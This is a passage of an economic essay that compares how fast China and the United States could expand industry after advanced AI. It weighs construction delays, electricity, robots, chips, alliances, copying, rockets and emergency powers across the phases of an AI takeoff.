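| Delay (years) | Growth rate per year | Doubling time (years) | Size after five years (start = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.69 | 1.0 | 32 |
| 0.5 | 0.53 | 1.3 | 14 |
| 1 | 0.44 | 1.6 | 9 |
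| 2 | 0.35 | 2.0 | 6 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 2.8 | 4 |

Suppose a fast builder has a delay of half a year and a slow builder a delay of two years. If they start together at the same size, the fast builder is about 2.5 times larger after five years. If the slow builder starts a year earlier, the fast builder overtakes it about 1.9 years after starting.

Binder calculates that a two-year head start gives a country a fourfold lead, because its economy doubles twice in that time. This holds only if the country builds quickly. With a two-year construction delay, the economy doubles only once in two years, so the same head start gives a twofold lead.

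The outcome depends heavily on the difference in delays. If the slow builder cut its delay from two years to one, the fast builder would need more than five years to make up a one-year head start. The real difference may be even smaller. In the 2010s, fabs took 675 days to build in China and 918 in the United States. Halving these times gives delays of about 0.9 and 1.3 years. After five years, China's economy would then be only 1.2 times as large as the American one, and China would need nearly ten years to make up a one-year head start.

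Most of the time needed to build an American power line passes before construction starts. The equation does not apply to that wait, because a developer waiting for a permit hasn't yet bought the steel, so little capital stands idle. If developers foresaw the boom and applied early for enough projects, slow approvals would not have to reduce growth. If they didn't, their first wave of projects would arrive years late. Slow permitting therefore delays growth more than it permanently slows it.

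The illustration also leaves out trade, consumption, natural resources, better technology and differences in starting size. It treats all output as interchangeable, so it can't represent a country with plenty of steel but too few chips.

### How China could lose the AI race and win the industrial one

In Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?* (January 2026), Davidson and the philosopher Will MacAskill discussed why authoritarian regimes might have a structural advantage in an industrial explosion, and whether such regimes could still achieve industrial dominance if they lost the race to AGI.

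China's biggest advantage is its starting position. It already generates 2.4 times as much electricity as the United States. In Binder's scenario with 50% savings and a half-year delay, American energy production would take nearly five years after full automation to grow to 2.4 times its starting level. China also makes more than half the world's steel, so its economy is closer to the mix of heavy industries that grows fastest.

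China also has more car factories that could be converted to make robots. In a September 2025 interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast, Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the forecasting group AI Futures Project, said he expects companies with superintelligent AI to do this, because cars and robots need similar parts. China makes about three times as many vehicles as the United States.

Chinese factories installed 295,000 industrial robots in 2024, more than the rest of the world combined, according to *Is China Leading the Robotics Revolution?* (Grant-Chapman, Li and colleagues, 2026). Chinese companies made 57% of the country's industrial robots, up from about a quarter a decade earlier. The paper cites an estimate that the materials for a robotic arm cost less than half as much in China as in the United States.

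These numbers make China look closer to automated industry than it is. Chinese factories have 166 robots per 10,000 workers, compared with 1,220 in South Korea. Grant-Chapman and colleagues point out that subsidies give companies a reason to exaggerate their robot purchases. Chinese companies made most of the roughly 16,000 humanoid robots sold in 2025, but people control many of them remotely. For an industrial explosion, the suppliers of motors, sensors and batteries probably matter more than the robots already in use.

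A one-party state may also find it easier to reinvest. China invests about 40% of its output, roughly twice the American share, and its leaders don't face voters who want higher consumption now. In Binder's example, two equal economies can grow at a rate of 0.8 a year. If one reinvests everything and the other reinvests half, the first produces about twice as much after two years. But a democracy in a race might save far more than usual, as the United States did during the Second World War.

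Kokotajlo also expects AI companies to hire millions of people to build in special economic zones, which have their own business rules. China has used such zones since 1980, and its government can requisition the land and choose which rules apply. An American zone would need cooperation from federal, state and local authorities, though a state such as Texas could offer much of it.

For the argument to hold, China needs timely access to AI that can run a factory, but it doesn't have to develop the best AI. Kokotajlo thinks Chinese spies could plausibly steal the trained parameters of a leading American model. If they did, the American head start could shrink to the time China needed to put the model to work.

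A commenter on *China won't win the AI race*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, likewise gives China a better chance in industrial automation than the essay does, but thinks winning there would be less decisive.

### Whether an American lead in AI would be enough

The former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner took the opposite view in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*. He expects the leader in AI to solve robotics too, and to have a far larger economy than its rivals within a decade. A large enough lead would outweigh China's present advantage in factories and electricity, for example if AI raised American output tenfold before China had anything similar.

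But American companies would have little reason to use their AI only at home. In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Davidson argues that AI is most valuable when combined with workers, machines and raw materials, most of which are outside the United States. For example, an American AI company might direct workers in German factories. Davidson therefore expects most manufacturing after AGI to happen abroad, even if the United States leads in AI.

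Chips could limit how many workers China's AI can direct or replace. Binder assumes a server with eight of Nvidia's H100 chips can do the mental work of about 130 workers, or 16 per chip. At that rate, China's current stock of roughly two million H100 equivalents could replace about 32 million workers, and the chips Huawei makes in 2026 could replace another 14 million. Nvidia's 2026 deliveries to the United States could replace about 270 million workers, more than the American workforce.

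China employs more than 100 million people in manufacturing alone, so it would probably have too few chips to automate all their jobs at once. But this depends on how much computing it takes to match a worker's thinking, and plausible estimates differ by a factor of 10,000. If the lowest are right, China already has plenty of chips for its industry, while the highest imply that even the United States has too few. If chips were scarce, China could use them first for robot factories and construction while people kept doing other jobs.

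### Allies, trade and copying

Davidson also considers growth that keeps speeding up. In his simplest model, a country's growth rate is proportional to its output, so an economy twice as large grows twice as fast, and the country that starts with the larger economy pulls further ahead until it produces nearly everything. In the illustration above, two countries with equal delays would instead keep the same ratio of output forever.

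Because countries can trade, the starting economy in a takeoff can be an alliance rather than a single country. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, so the other countries could outgrow it by trading with each other. Together with its allies, it produces more than half. The alliance would also include the Dutch, Japanese, South Korean and Taiwanese companies that make the best chips and the tools for them. The argument that China would build fastest is therefore much weaker against the alliance than against the United States alone.

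But the alliance would have to hold together. Some of its members trade more with China than with the United States, and they may not want to depend entirely on American AI. If the alliance cut China off, China would lose foreign customers and suppliers, but its broad range of industries would help it cope.

Davidson finds copying the most convincing objection to the idea that one country could outgrow the rest of the world. The leader has to discover new technologies, while others can study its products, hire its engineers or hack its computers. Stopping this would take a large, coordinated effort, and American companies would lose sales abroad. Copying helps China catch up in AI, but it would also make it harder for China to keep a lead later. If Chinese engineers developed a better robot factory, other countries could buy the robots and take them apart.

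### Rockets

The United States has a large industrial advantage in space launch, which China can't yet match. According to Forethought's *ForeWord*, Davidson and his former colleague Avi Parrack discussed in November 2026 why SpaceX could give the United States around 99% of the world's launch capacity once its giant Starship rocket is in service. They asked whether this could make up for China pulling ahead on Earth. Less than a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches the Earth, so a country that dominated the solar system could eventually have a far larger economy than any on the ground.

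The leader might claim scarce orbits first, and weapons in space could stop rivals from launching anything. Rivals could respond by jamming or hacking satellites or attacking launch sites. Dominance in space might also break nuclear deterrence. Parrack expects the United States to build the capability to do that but choose not to use it.

China is also catching up in space. *How Innovative Is China's Space Industry?* (Scherer 2026) finds that China has a large manufacturing base for rockets and spacecraft that allows rapid expansion. Space would probably matter late in an industrial explosion, because a country would first need factories on Earth to make the equipment it launched. American rockets would therefore be a weak substitute for power plants during the first few years, unless the United States used them for military coercion.

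### Emergency powers in the United States

American delays partly reflect choices that the government could reverse. A democracy can redirect its industry quickly, as the United States did in the Second World War. It built a few thousand aircraft a year before the war and about 96,000 in 1944, many of them in plants run by car companies. Kokotajlo used such examples to forecast how fast superintelligent AI could transform an economy. He estimated that it would be about five times faster than people in wartime, since the best human managers are already much faster than average ones, but that multiplier is little more than a guess.

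The US government already has some of the powers needed to shorten the American delay. The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president make companies fill national defence orders before others. Congress could go further and exempt certain power lines and factories from state approval and most lawsuits. In the illustration, cutting the delay from two years to one nearly triples the time a faster rival needs to overcome a one-year head start.

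Officials would have to act before the shortage became obvious, because a transmission line takes years to build even after it is approved. They could also decide who gets scarce transformers first. Voters who already oppose data centers might resist emergency rules for them, particularly if AI were taking their jobs.

Competition between US states could speed up building even without an emergency. Binder argues that if one state banned the robots, companies would build in another, which would collect the profits. American governors would then have some of the same reasons as Chinese mayors to attract factories.

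### Mistakes at larger scale

Fast construction is worth less if officials choose the wrong projects. In *Why China can't win the AI-led industrial revolution*, Guo and Xu (2026) argue that China's system of economic governance prevents it from leading. They describe a cycle in which weak demand, excess capacity and falling prices reinforce one another.

Weak consumer demand would matter less in an industrial explosion, since most output would go into new factories rather than to consumers. Today's surplus could even help, because the economy would need as many solar panels and motors as it could get. But China would first have to finance the investment, and companies with falling prices and heavy debts would struggle to pay for expensive new technology.

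Waste would remain a problem at any level of demand. In the illustration, the fast builder loses its entire growth advantage over the slow builder if about 40% of its investment produces nothing useful. That share is conceivable for China's worst investment booms, given the many idle data centers, but it would be very high for a whole economy. If the difference in delays is smaller, as fab construction times suggest, much less waste would erase the advantage.

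AI might help planners notice a surplus sooner, but local officials would still have a reason to exaggerate the success of their projects, and AI could let them build far more before anyone in Beijing reacted. American investors make mistakes too, but they usually lose their own money and stop. During a race, though, the American government might protect them from losses, which would make their incentives more like those of Chinese state companies.

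### Who has the edge in each phase

Which country could build fastest is not the same question at every point in a takeoff.

| Phase | What limits growth | Who has the edge |
|---|---|---|
| Compute-limited | AI chips and the quality of AI research | United States |
| AI-directed human labour | Workers, factories, materials and access to good AI | China, if its AI is nearly as good |
| Automated industry | How fast factories, mines and power plants can multiply | China, unless the United States has a long head start or works closely with its allies |

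In the compute-limited phase, AI improves itself mainly using existing chips. The United States has received about seven times as much AI computing power as China since 2022, so it should lead. Construction speed matters in this phase mostly for data centers and their power supply, and the fastest American companies already build those very quickly.

When AI directs human workers, it can improve production without waiting for new robots, which favours the country with the most workers and factories. China has several times as many manufacturing workers as the United States. But it could lose this advantage if American AI were a year or two ahead and the United States shared it with allies such as Japan, Germany and South Korea. They could then gain more from directing their own workers than China could with weaker AI and fewer chips.

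Construction speed matters most in automated industry. China would start with more electricity, more heavy industry and better supplies of robot parts, and it could approve sites and power lines faster. But automation would make some of China's advantages less important, especially its large workforce. If robots and AI worked equally well everywhere, the United States could narrow the gap by suspending rules that slow construction, while China could not acquire advanced chip tools just by changing the law.

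The three phases would overlap, and a country that led in the first could keep its rival from competing on equal terms later. With much better AI, it might disable the rival's networks, develop superior weapons or persuade other countries to join it before robot factories became common. If the compute-limited phase lasted only months and gave the United States that kind of power, China's faster construction might come too late to matter. If AI improved more gradually, or if both countries had similar systems within a year or two, the outcome would depend on how fast each could build factories and power plants, and China would probably build faster.
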